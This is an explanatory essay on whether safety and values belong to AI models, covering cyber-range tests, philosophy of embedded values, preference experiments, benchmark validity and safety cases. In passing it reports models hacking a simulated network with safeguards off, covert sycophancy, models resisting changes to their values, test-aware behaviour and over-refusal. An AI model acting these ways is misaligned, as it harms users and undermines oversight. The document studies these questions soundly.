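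*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that working on safety sometimes makes sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its use. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't address the title's question of whether safety is a property of the model, because the best place to fix a problem need not be where the problem lies. A council can make a dangerous bend safer by lowering the speed limit, and a company can reduce the danger from a model's cyber ability by choosing its customers carefully.

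### A capability claim and its conditions

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported how three OpenAI models did on the institute's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated company network for testing attacks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not planted any weakness for the models to find. No model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until that April, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

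The conditions of the test are as important as the score:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the versions that the public can use.
- The simulation had no security team that might have noticed the attack and responded.
- A mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

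With these conditions included, the claim is that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards and with some extra help at the start, can take over a well-protected network that nobody is guarding. It did so in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This is a claim about a disposition, like the claim that a glass would break if someone struck it without its packing. The institute removed the safeguards because it wanted to learn about the model itself.

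The result doesn't show how often an attack on a real company would succeed, because we can't tell from this test whether a good security team would have stopped the model early on or been too slow. But all three models attacked the same simulated network, so we can learn something about their abilities from the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models can do something the older one can't, unless the head start explains the difference, which seems unlikely given how complete the difference was.

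Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome such a test. They thought that testers should stop asking whether people could misuse a model, since the answer was always yes, and should look for early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, such as automate a complex cyberattack. In early 2024 that was still only a possibility, and they could judge that open models added little risk in cybersecurity. The Astra models have now carried out such an attack in a simulation, so anyone making the same judgement today needs new evidence.

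### Whether a relational property can belong to a model

Meeting a fairness criterion and being safe can both be properties of a model even though they depend on things outside it, just as weight is a property of a brick even though it depends on gravity. The tax program's precision in the west depends on the taxpayers there, but it is still a property of the program. If the office tried another program on the same taxpayers and its precision was 80%, the difference would be due to the programs.

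Dobbe is right that we can't say whether a model is safe without saying something about its use. But we can include the use in the claim, and the claim can still be about the model. Likewise, "This model is fair" leaves out the population, the threshold and the criterion. Once someone specifies them, the claim can be true of the model, and it might be false of another model in the same conditions.

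Leveson's argument is a stronger objection because it is about parts and wholes, not just context. In the car whose brakes need 40 metres, the danger comes from a mismatch between two components, each of which would be harmless if paired with a different component, so the safety or danger belongs to the combination. The risk that a face search leads to a wrongful arrest also depends on a combination: the software, its threshold, the quality of the picture, and whether the officer knows that a match isn't evidence. We can't attribute that risk to the software alone, although we can attribute a false-match rate to it at a given threshold.

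Even so, the claim that no model can be safe in isolation seems too strong. A small model that can only predict tomorrow's temperature can't help anyone break into a network in any realistic context, unless they retrain it into something else, so it is safe with respect to that hazard. It may not be safe with respect to others, since a wrong forecast could send a fishing boat into a storm. A model can therefore be safe against a particular harm because it is unable to cause it, but it can't on its own be safe against every harm in every use. A general-purpose model also has far more uses than one that only predicts temperature.

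This also explains why danger is usually easier to establish than safety. The institute needed only one set of conditions in which GPT-6.2 Astra used a dangerous ability to show that the model has it, whereas showing that a hospital or police force can use a model safely requires considering all the conditions likely to arise there. The structured argument for such a conclusion is called a *safety case*, and a test of the model alone can be only part of it.

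*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) distinguishes the properties of an AI system from the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope it will have. It gives the example of a model whose licence lets anyone modify it, although few people can afford the computers to do so. The developer controls the licence but not the price of computer chips. Similarly, a developer can give a hospital a model with a low error rate, but only the hospital can make sure that somebody checks the doses.

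Even when the conditions are fully described, someone still has to judge what is acceptable. The police chiefs who restored the lower threshold knew this would bring back most of the bias, and the officer responsible for the database said they had done it to protect the public. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He and the police chiefs could agree about how often the software wrongly matches a black woman's face at either threshold and still disagree about whether the police should use it.

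## Whether an AI model can hold values of its own

Fussey and the police chiefs disagree partly because they care about different things. The face-search software only measures how alike two pictures are and doesn't care about anything. But some AI systems now choose between courses of action and carry them out, and people call these systems honest, cautious or eager to please. Someone who calls a chatbot honest may mean that it tells the truth and also that honesty matters to it.

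### An artifact with goals

Pitt's definition of a value requires endorsing a state of affairs and acting on that endorsement. A dike cannot do this, but Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that an *artificial agent* can. An artificial agent is a system that pursues goals by interacting with its surroundings, without a person directing each step. One of their examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its preferred state of affairs is a won game, and it chooses moves that bring a win closer. They argue that if an agent pursued a morally better state of affairs in the same way, it would have a moral value embedded in it.

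The difficulty is the word "endorsement", because a system can pursue a goal without endorsing it. AlphaGo plays to win, but it has no opinion about whether winning at Go is worthwhile. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, and few people would say it endorses that temperature.

If endorsing only means ranking states of affairs and acting on the ranking, AlphaGo endorses winning, and the strong neutrality thesis is false on Pitt's own definition. If endorsing requires a mind, AlphaGo is probably not a counterexample. But the strong thesis is about what is possible, so Pitt would then have to show that nobody could ever build an artifact with a mind, and his questions about the colour and weight of values don't show that.

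### Embodying values without holding them

In 2020 van de Poel extended his designed-for account to artificial agents. He concluded that they can embody values, as dikes do, but lack the intentions and moral agency of people. On his account, people have values but don't embody them, because nobody designed people.

He relied on a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. The last column gives van de Poel's view of each kind.

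| Kind of agent | What it is like | Does it embody values? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethical impact agent** | Its work has good or bad effects on people | No, because nobody designed it for those effects |
| **Implicit ethical agent** | Its designers made it behave in line with a value, as a cash machine shows the correct balance | Yes, if it works |
| **Explicit ethical agent** | It represents ethical categories and reasons about them | It depends on where it got them |
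| **Full ethical agent** | It also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do | Humans have values instead |

Unlike a dike, an artificial agent can lose a value by learning. Van de Poel says that an agent *disembodies* a value if it adapts so that it no longer serves that value in normal circumstances. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Some of them set out to corrupt it, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist messages. If Microsoft designed Tay to be polite, then Tay disembodied politeness within hours.

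Most current chatbots can't go wrong in quite this way. They run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue or answer other text, and whose weights normally stay fixed after training. A user's messages can still change how the model behaves for the rest of the conversation, but not for other users.

Language models now routinely respond to the moral features of a situation. If that is what van de Poel meant by ethical sensitivity, his remark that it was not yet possible to give artificial agents anything like it is out of date. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) found in *Values in the Wild* that Anthropic's Claude models tended to bring up healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events.

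Van de Poel also thought that artificial agents can't embed values in other things, because they have no intentions. But researchers now often use language models instead of people to judge other models' answers, as Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. When developers train a model on such judgments, the model that made them helps to shape the new model's behaviour, whether or not it has intentions. Van de Poel's doubts about machine consciousness and free will remain, since a model's skill at discussing ethics doesn't settle them.

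### Representing a value and having it

Swoboda and Lauwaert set a higher standard for embodying a value than van de Poel does. They deny that a cash machine embodies honesty, because it has no representation of honesty and only follows instructions to display the right number. An explicit ethical agent has a *model of morality*, which ranks the available options from better to worse. They say the agent embodies the value if this ranking reliably guides what it does.

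They take their evidence from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games in which players often get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. Its creators tried two ways of making agents behave better:

- They gave one agent an *artificial conscience*, a separate language model that scores each possible action for immorality. A high score makes the agent less likely to choose the action.
- They gave the language model GPT-4 written instructions to be kind and not to lie, steal or harm others.

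The agent with the conscience did better than the same agent without it on ten of thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. The instructions improved GPT-4's behaviour on everything except deception, where it did slightly worse. Swoboda and Lauwaert call the agents' decisions "consistently aligned with moral value", which seems too generous, because an agent can improve and still behave wrongly.

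Even perfect results would leave open whether the agents had the values. Representing a value is not enough, because a con artist needs an accurate idea of honesty to imitate an honest person. Swoboda and Lauwaert can reply that this idea doesn't guide the con artist to act honestly. But guidance may not be enough either. A speed limiter guides a lorry without making its driver care about safety, and the artificial conscience works in a similar way. The game-playing part of the agent still seeks only achievements, and without the conscience it would shoot people for points again.

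With GPT-4, the values were in the instructions, which someone could have replaced with instructions to be cruel. It therefore seems better to attribute the kindness to GPT-4 with those instructions than to GPT-4 itself. Swoboda and Lauwaert's example of an honest person is someone who could slip an expensive book into their bag unseen but doesn't. We call that person honest because their honesty doesn't depend on a sign telling them not to steal. A model trained to be honest is more like this person, since its tendency to tell the truth is in its weights and may persist when nobody tells it to be honest.

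Swoboda and Lauwaert claim only that such agents can "do ethics" as a program can play chess, not that they are full ethical agents. That may be enough to refute the neutrality thesis, but it isn't enough to show that anything matters to the agents.

### Values that stay with people

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, deny that AI systems even embody values. They say that a value is what some person or group regards as important, and that a string of ones and zeros can't contain that. People attribute values to a system because of what it does among them. Technology also changes what people mean by their value words, and they call this two-way influence *co-production*. They think the chatbot Tay gave the word "racism" a new meaning by providing a new kind of example.

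Johnson and Verdicchio describe an advertisement for science and engineering jobs that a social network showed to fewer women than men. The advertisement was gender-neutral, and the network's program auctioned space on each user's screen. But other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the whole system, including the advertisers, not from the code.

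Another of their examples is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. If Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, the system stops protecting people, although nobody has changed its code. They ask van de Poel whether the value of protecting Israeli lives has then become "disembedded".

Van de Poel could answer that the protection is relational, like a dike's, because it depends on the attackers as well as the system. That doesn't mean it exists only in the minds of the people who talk about it.

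Johnson and Verdicchio offer even less argument against AI systems *holding* values. If a value is whatever someone regards as important, the question is whether an AI system can regard anything as important. They assume it can't when they write that people are the ones who entertain notions of value.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and Heylighen traces the difference between good and bad to this need. A thirsty animal, for example, looks for water because evolution eliminated animals that didn't. An AI system has no need to rebuild itself, since engineers maintain its hardware and it would do nothing to restore a failing power supply.

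Heylighen defines values in general as systematic preferences, and he accepts that language models absorb such preferences from human text. He denies only that the preferences arise from a drive of the model's own and that anything feels good or bad to it. But people also learn many of their values. A woman who learned from her parents to care about fair wages doesn't care any less because she learned it from them, and she may go on hunger strike for fair wages despite her instinct to survive.

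Heylighen also infers that we needn't worry about AI systems wanting power, because they didn't evolve by competing for resources. That doesn't follow. An agent that has to finish a month-long calculation has a reason to keep its computers running, and perhaps to get more of them, even if it has no interest in surviving afterward.

### Tests of what models prefer

If researchers treat a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, they can study a model's preferences without settling whether it has a mind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowed only the answers "A" or "B", and repeated the questions with the options in both orders.

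The study tested whether the models' answers were coherent. A model that prefers the parrot to a kayak and the kayak to a bicycle should also prefer the parrot to the bicycle. If it prefers the bicycle to the parrot, its preferences form a circle. Choosing at random in all three comparisons would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are circular. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

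Coherence alone doesn't show that a model cares about the outcomes. Someone who always chose the option that comes first in the alphabet would never have circular preferences. But an alphabetical rule wouldn't explain some of the other results. In larger models, the value of a gamble was close to the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the rankings from the models' internal activity, although this doesn't prove that the activity causes the choices.

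The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. It ranked the countries unequally when it had to favour one, but answered "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the question. They had other reasons to doubt it. In a survey of opinions, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking for reasons first also changed how models rated job applicants' cover letters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that asking a model to reason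 before answering significantly affected which values it seemed to have.

However, the "no preference" result doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, who had written that GPT-4o might deny such a preference if asked directly. A hiring manager might say that all nationalities are equal and still favour one whenever forced to choose. On a dispositional reading, GPT-4o is disposed to treat lives equally when it can, but to rank them when forced to choose. Both dispositions are facts about the model, and the first is more relevant to most conversations. The second would matter if a hospital made the model choose between patients with no third option.

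Some changes of wording make little difference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found persisted across seven languages and changes of phrasing, although it argues that the setting in which people use a model reshapes its preferences. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by about 9%, but changed their decisions in described situations by only 2.5%. A model's decisions in such situations may therefore be better evidence of its dispositions than its reports about itself.

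### Making models do what they choose

The models in Mazeika and colleagues' study chose between outcomes they never received, such as a parrot. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them start on the task they chose. In one experiment, a model might choose between writing 10 or 20 Roman numerals, or between writing 10 or 20 crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for other tasks with the same amount of output, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

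The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, this effect would lead a model to choose the other question about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and think that a helpful and honest model wouldn't do it. But an honest person may also hope that nobody asks about a friend's bad novel, because they would feel bound to tell the truth.

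The aversion to tedium is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that developers and users select AI systems for being useful. Many people want AI systems to do their tedious work, so it is unclear why training would make models avoid it. The models may have picked up the aversion from human complaints about boring jobs. Wang and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no access to the models from before developers trained them to be assistants.

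Their results on coherence are less secure. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, but several models also tended to pick an option because of its position on the page. When the researchers left out the models that did this most, the trend weakened for everyday questions and was no longer clear for professional tasks.

### Values in real conversations

Huang and other Anthropic researchers studied how Claude behaves outside of tests. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgment. A Claude model then labelled the values that appeared to influence each answer. It found 3,307 values, of which the most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism and transparency.

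The researchers say they are describing patterns in the answers, not properties inside the model. That caution is sensible, because a good cookbook is also helpful, professional and clear. Unlike a cookbook, Claude sometimes refused. In 3% of conversations it strongly resisted what the user wanted, often when people sought harmful or unethical material. In about 20% of supportive exchanges it repeated a value the user had expressed, compared with only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. So Claude doesn't just reflect its users' values, though it may still be reflecting those of its developers, since Anthropic trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

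Anthropic has since compared the values that different Claude models express in different languages. The Decoder reports that the study covered 309,815 conversations from May 2026 and found systematic differences between models and between languages. The researchers reduced the values to four dimensions, but these captured only about 15% of the variation left after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. If one model expresses different values in different languages, we can't describe its dispositions without mentioning the language.

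### Preferring and endorsing

Smart and colleagues read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values, relying on preferences instead. Values and preferences are also easy to confuse in these experiments. A model that would rather write crossword clues than Roman numerals has a preference, but we wouldn't normally call that preference a value.

On Lewis's account, valuing something means wanting to want it, which offers a way to distinguish values from other preferences. One of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing whether models want to have the preferences they have. They asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept big reversals.

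When a model gives low ratings to futures in which it loses its values, it seems to have a preference about preferences, which no thermostat has. But it might rate those futures low because people in its training text usually dislike the idea of losing their convictions, and its answers have no consequences for it. The evidence would be stronger if a model said that it would rather not avoid tedious work, and then chose the tedious task with the 20 Roman numerals.

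## How a value claim about an AI system can be checked

A chatbot could be safe for teenagers without caring about them, just as a childproof cap protects small children without caring about them. So we can check the claim "this chatbot is safe for teenagers" without settling whether the chatbot has values of its own. The claim is still hard to check because it leaves out most of what we would need to know.

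### What the claim leaves out

If safety is relational, the chatbot's safety depends partly on who uses it and how. If safety is also dispositional, it depends on what would happen in conversations nobody has had yet. The claim that the chatbot is safe therefore has no definite meaning until we specify five things. The answers in this table are invented examples.

| What we have to specify | One possible answer |
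|---|---|
| **The bearer** (the thing we are calling safe) | The company's app, with its filters and age settings, in the version released in March |
| **The people affected** | Users aged 13 to 17, including those with an eating disorder |
| **The conditions** | Private conversations, some of them hours long, with no adult present |
| **The conception of safety** | The chatbot doesn't encourage extreme dieting |
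| **The threshold** | It does so in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations about food |

Changing any of these answers can make a true claim false. The app might meet the threshold even if the language model inside it would not meet it without the filters. The chatbot might give sensible advice for the first ten minutes but dangerous advice after three hours.

A threshold can also be less strict than it sounds. If teenagers have two million conversations about food with the chatbot each month, the chatbot could encourage extreme dieting in nearly 200 of those conversations and still meet the threshold in the table.

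People rarely spell all this out when they call a dike safe, because their listeners can usually guess what they mean. When someone calls a chatbot safe, listeners' guesses are more likely to differ. The company's lawyer may mean that the app blocks certain material, while a parent may mean that using it won't harm their daughter.

### From a value to an observation

Engineers can't directly build a value such as safety into a system. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a *values hierarchy* with three levels: values, norms that apply them in a particular context, and design requirements that engineers can follow.

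Designers also have to decide what they mean by the value. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If the designers think of privacy as secrecy, they should collect as little data as possible. If they think of it as control, they need to let users choose who sees what. If they think it means sharing information only where appropriate, they first have to find out what kinds of sharing people consider appropriate. For example, people tell their doctor things they wouldn't tell their employer.

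"Safe for teenagers" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean only that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, or also that it helps a teenager in danger. A chatbot that refuses to discuss food meets the first definition but may not meet the second, because it would not help a girl who has stopped eating.

If the company chooses the narrower conception, it might adopt the norm that the chatbot must not encourage teenagers to eat dangerously little, and then require that the chatbot never suggest eating fewer than a certain number of calories a day to anyone under 18. One can also start from a requirement and ask what it is for. A requirement that the app ask for users' dates of birth, for example, may be meant to protect teenagers or to protect the company in court.

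Van de Poel's hierarchy is mainly a tool for designers. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) offers a similar scheme for assessing AI systems, called VCIO after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Applied to the chatbot, it might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| **Value** | The safety of teenagers |
| **Criterion**, which defines when the system fulfils or violates the value | The chatbot doesn't encourage extreme dieting |
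| **Indicator**, a question that helps to show whether the system meets the criterion | When test users who say they are 14 ask how to lose weight, how often does the chatbot recommend eating dangerously little? |
| **Observables**, the possible answers, from best to worst | In fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations; in up to 1 in 1,000; more often than that |

*Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) adds principles between values and criteria. It treats a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action, so its principles serve much the same purpose as van de Poel's norms.

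The AI Ethics Impact Group stresses that we can't deduce one level from the level above it. Its example is a lake that supplies drinking water and also contains fish. Low phosphate is better for the people who drink the water than for those who catch the fish. The same measurement can therefore count for or against the water's quality, and a more accurate one won't settle which criterion to use.

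The group says that its scheme describes AI systems and leaves regulators and users to decide what is acceptable. A later standard based on the scheme, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, also sets no minimum level, but companies, users or governments can set one.

But the scheme isn't neutral, because someone has to rank the possible answers. In the group's example for transparency, one indicator is who has access to information about the data and the model, and the best answer is "everyone". A bank that worries about fraudsters studying its system might rank that answer lower.

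### Whether a test measures safety

Counting dangerous replies may be a reasonable way to estimate safety, though it isn't the same as measuring it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied tools that social scientists use for such problems to the study of fair computer systems. Social scientists can't observe a person's socioeconomic status, for example, so they infer it from things like income, education and occupation. They call the status a *construct* and *operationalise* it by choosing something measurable to stand for it.

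Pitt treated the height of a bridge as a measurement, unlike a value. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring a person's height involves choices. We don't usually include shoes, although they affect whether someone will bump their head. A kitchen designer may need the sitting height of a person who uses a wheelchair. People rarely argue about these choices, which may be why height seems much more objective than safety.

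A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that rated teachers by their students' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

Reliability isn't enough, however. A program that counted how often the chatbot used the word "diet" would be perfectly reliable and a very poor test of safety. A test also needs construct validity, of which Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects. We can apply them to a test for dangerous dieting advice:

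| Aspect | What to check |
|---|---|
| **Face validity** | Do the scores look plausible? |
| **Content validity** | Does the test cover everything relevant, including long conversations and teenagers' slang? |
| **Convergent validity** | Do the scores agree with those from other, well-established tests of the same thing? |
| **Discriminant validity** | Or do they mostly reflect something else, such as how well the chatbot reads English? |
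| **Predictive validity** | Do they predict related facts that the test didn't use, such as how many parents complain? |
| **Hypothesis validity** | Do they fit what we have good reason to expect, for example that filters reduce dangerous advice? |
| **Consequential validity** | What happens when people rely on the scores? Might companies make their chatbots refuse every question about food? |

Agreement between tests can be misleading if the tests share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other programs that also use arrests as a proxy for crimes.

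If another language model decides which replies in the test conversations are dangerous, we have to check that judge as well as the chatbot. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same ideas about measurement to such judges and distinguishes random from systematic errors. Testing more conversations helps with random errors, such as occasionally misreading a reply, but not with systematic ones, such as never recognising a slang word for starving oneself.

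### What AI benchmarks measure

Researchers usually compare language models with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring. For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
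- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark had construct validity.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

These percentages are approximate, because independent reviews of the same papers agreed only moderately. For 46 of the papers, the average agreement between two reviews was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the percentage for statistics is so low that a moderate error wouldn't change the conclusion.

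The lack of statistics matters especially for rare failures. Suppose the chatbot gets through 1,000 test conversations without encouraging extreme dieting. A chatbot that did so in 3 out of 1,000 conversations would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing this test by luck, so the result is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and those conversations would have to be typical of the ones teenagers really have.

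Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for something like convergent and discriminant validity in benchmark scores. They collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how 48 of the benchmarks ranked the models. We might expect two benchmarks that both measure bias to rank models similarly. But among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, the rankings were often nearly unrelated and sometimes negatively correlated.

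One popular bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. This is worrying because companies releasing a new model often report no other measure of bias.

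The scoring method also mattered. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as a judge predicted similar rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

Weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors rate the health of newborns by adding up scores for five signs, which needn't be correlated. Safety may be similar, since a chatbot could respond safely to questions about dieting but not to questions about gambling. If so, a parent would learn more from separate scores than from an average, which could hide a serious weakness.

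In one case, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company that measured only refusals might therefore choose a chatbot that turns away teenagers who need help.

All the benchmarks in the study consisted of single exchanges. They can't show what a chatbot would do in the third hour of a conversation with a lonely 14-year-old, so on their own they have little content validity for the claim about teenagers.

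### Design records, tests and incidents

The evidence we need also depends on whether we are asking about intended, embodied or realized value. To find out what value the company intended, we can look at design documents, meeting minutes and the instructions it used in training. These might show that the company cared about teenagers, or that it discussed the danger and decided to do nothing, but they can't show that the chatbot works.

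We have to test the chatbot in the conditions of proper use to learn what value it embodies. These conditions should include anything real teenagers can be expected to do, such as lying about their age. If a filter masks the model's tendency to give dangerous advice, the testers should also find out how easily users can bypass the filter. A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it will respond to real teenagers.

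To check realized value, we need to know what happened to the people who used the chatbot. Incident reports are useful but hard to interpret. A company that makes reporting easy may receive more complaints than a company with a more dangerous product. Even an accurate count wouldn't show what the chatbot caused, since teenagers who already have an eating disorder may be more likely to ask it about food. If a company introduced a safeguard for a random half of its teenage users, comparing the two halves would give better evidence of what the safeguard does.

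*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. Most of the papers named several intended values, most often transparency (26 papers), fairness (19) and accountability (12). The review concludes that the values people intend for AI systems, the values the systems embody and the values the systems realize in practice differ significantly. For instance, explanations meant to help people judge a system may instead give them unjustified confidence in it.

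The review covers what researchers wrote and doesn't follow particular systems from design to use, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur. It does show, however, that in 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers didn't explicitly check either that a system met its specifications or that it worked in real conditions. Five of the other nine relied on surveys. A survey can show whether people trust a system but not whether they are right to, since the villagers also trusted the dike that was full of muskrat burrows.

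### Safety cases and model updates

No single piece of evidence is enough to show that the chatbot is safe for teenagers, so the company needs a safety case that explains how the pieces fit together. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide such a case into three kinds of parts, which for the chatbot might include:

- **A claim:** the March version encourages extreme dieting in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of teenagers' conversations about food.
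- **Evidence:** it didn't do so in any of 30,000 test conversations.
- **An argument connecting them:** the test conversations were similar enough to real ones for the result to carry over.

This structure lets critics see which part of the argument they disagree with. A doctor might accept that the chatbot passed all 30,000 tests but point out that the test users were far more direct than teenagers hiding an eating disorder. That would undermine the argument even if the test results were perfect.

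Safety cases come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers write a precise specification and can predict fairly well how each part will behave. Once they have justified a design, its safety case usually changes little until they change the design. AI developers, by contrast, often discover what a model can do only after training it.

The company that runs the app also may not control the model inside it. Suppose it rents the model from another company, which replaces the model in June. The 30,000 conversations are still good evidence about the March version, but users no longer have that version. The new model may well be safer, but the old safety case doesn't show that it is. Lee and colleagues point out that such changes can happen without notice.

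The company could pay to keep the old model or repeat the tests after every update. A short test would detect a large change for the worse, but 1,000 conversations without a failure wouldn't be enough to support the original claim. Lee and colleagues recommend continually updating the safety case with results from testing and monitoring the system in use.

Developers sometimes argue instead that a new system is no worse than what people used before. This comparison is relevant if teenagers would otherwise get dieting advice from a search engine. But perhaps nobody has ever shown that the search engine was safe for them, so the chatbot could pass the comparison and still be dangerous.

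### Who chooses the conception and the threshold

Even a perfect test of how often the chatbot encourages extreme dieting would not show whether safety also includes helping a teenager who has stopped eating, or how many failures are acceptable. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about the COMPAS dispute, in which the two sides measured different things because they had different conceptions of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue openly about such choices, because the people affected may be unable to follow an argument about values if it looks like one about mathematics.

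We might hope to settle the matter by asking everyone affected and combining their answers. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call combining people's values "a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimization problem". To see why, suppose a teenager tells the chatbot that she has stopped eating. It could alert a parent, talk to her and urge her to get help, or refuse to discuss the subject. Three groups rank these responses as follows:

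| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parents** | Alert | Talk | Refuse |
| **Teenagers** | Talk | Refuse | Alert |
| **The company** | Refuse | Alert | Talk |

Two of the three groups prefer alerting a parent to talking, two prefer talking to refusing, and two prefer refusing to alerting a parent. Whichever response they choose, a majority would prefer a different one, and a more accurate survey wouldn't solve this problem. Giving each group one vote and leaving out doctors are also moral choices.

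Van de Poel suggests that designers, their clients and the people affected examine together their reasons for wanting particular values. He doesn't think designers or their clients should make the decision alone. He also thinks we shouldn't simply accept what the people affected want, since some people want to discriminate against others. He warns that if the groups merely bargain, the result may favour the most powerful and neglect people with little influence, who in this case could easily include the teenagers.

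There is a good reason not to let the company choose the conception of safety and the threshold. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that companies lose money by advertising the weaknesses of their products, and a company that made both choices could make them so that its product had no weaknesses to report. Engineers and doctors are well placed to choose the indicators, but a public body that has to listen to parents and teenagers and give reasons for its decision seems better suited to choose the conception and threshold.

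A regulator wouldn't have to wait for everyone to agree on what safety means. Van de Poel notes that people can agree on design requirements even when they disagree about the values behind them. Parents who want alerts and teenagers who don't can agree that the chatbot should never recommend starving, and the regulator could require that while they continue to argue about alerts.
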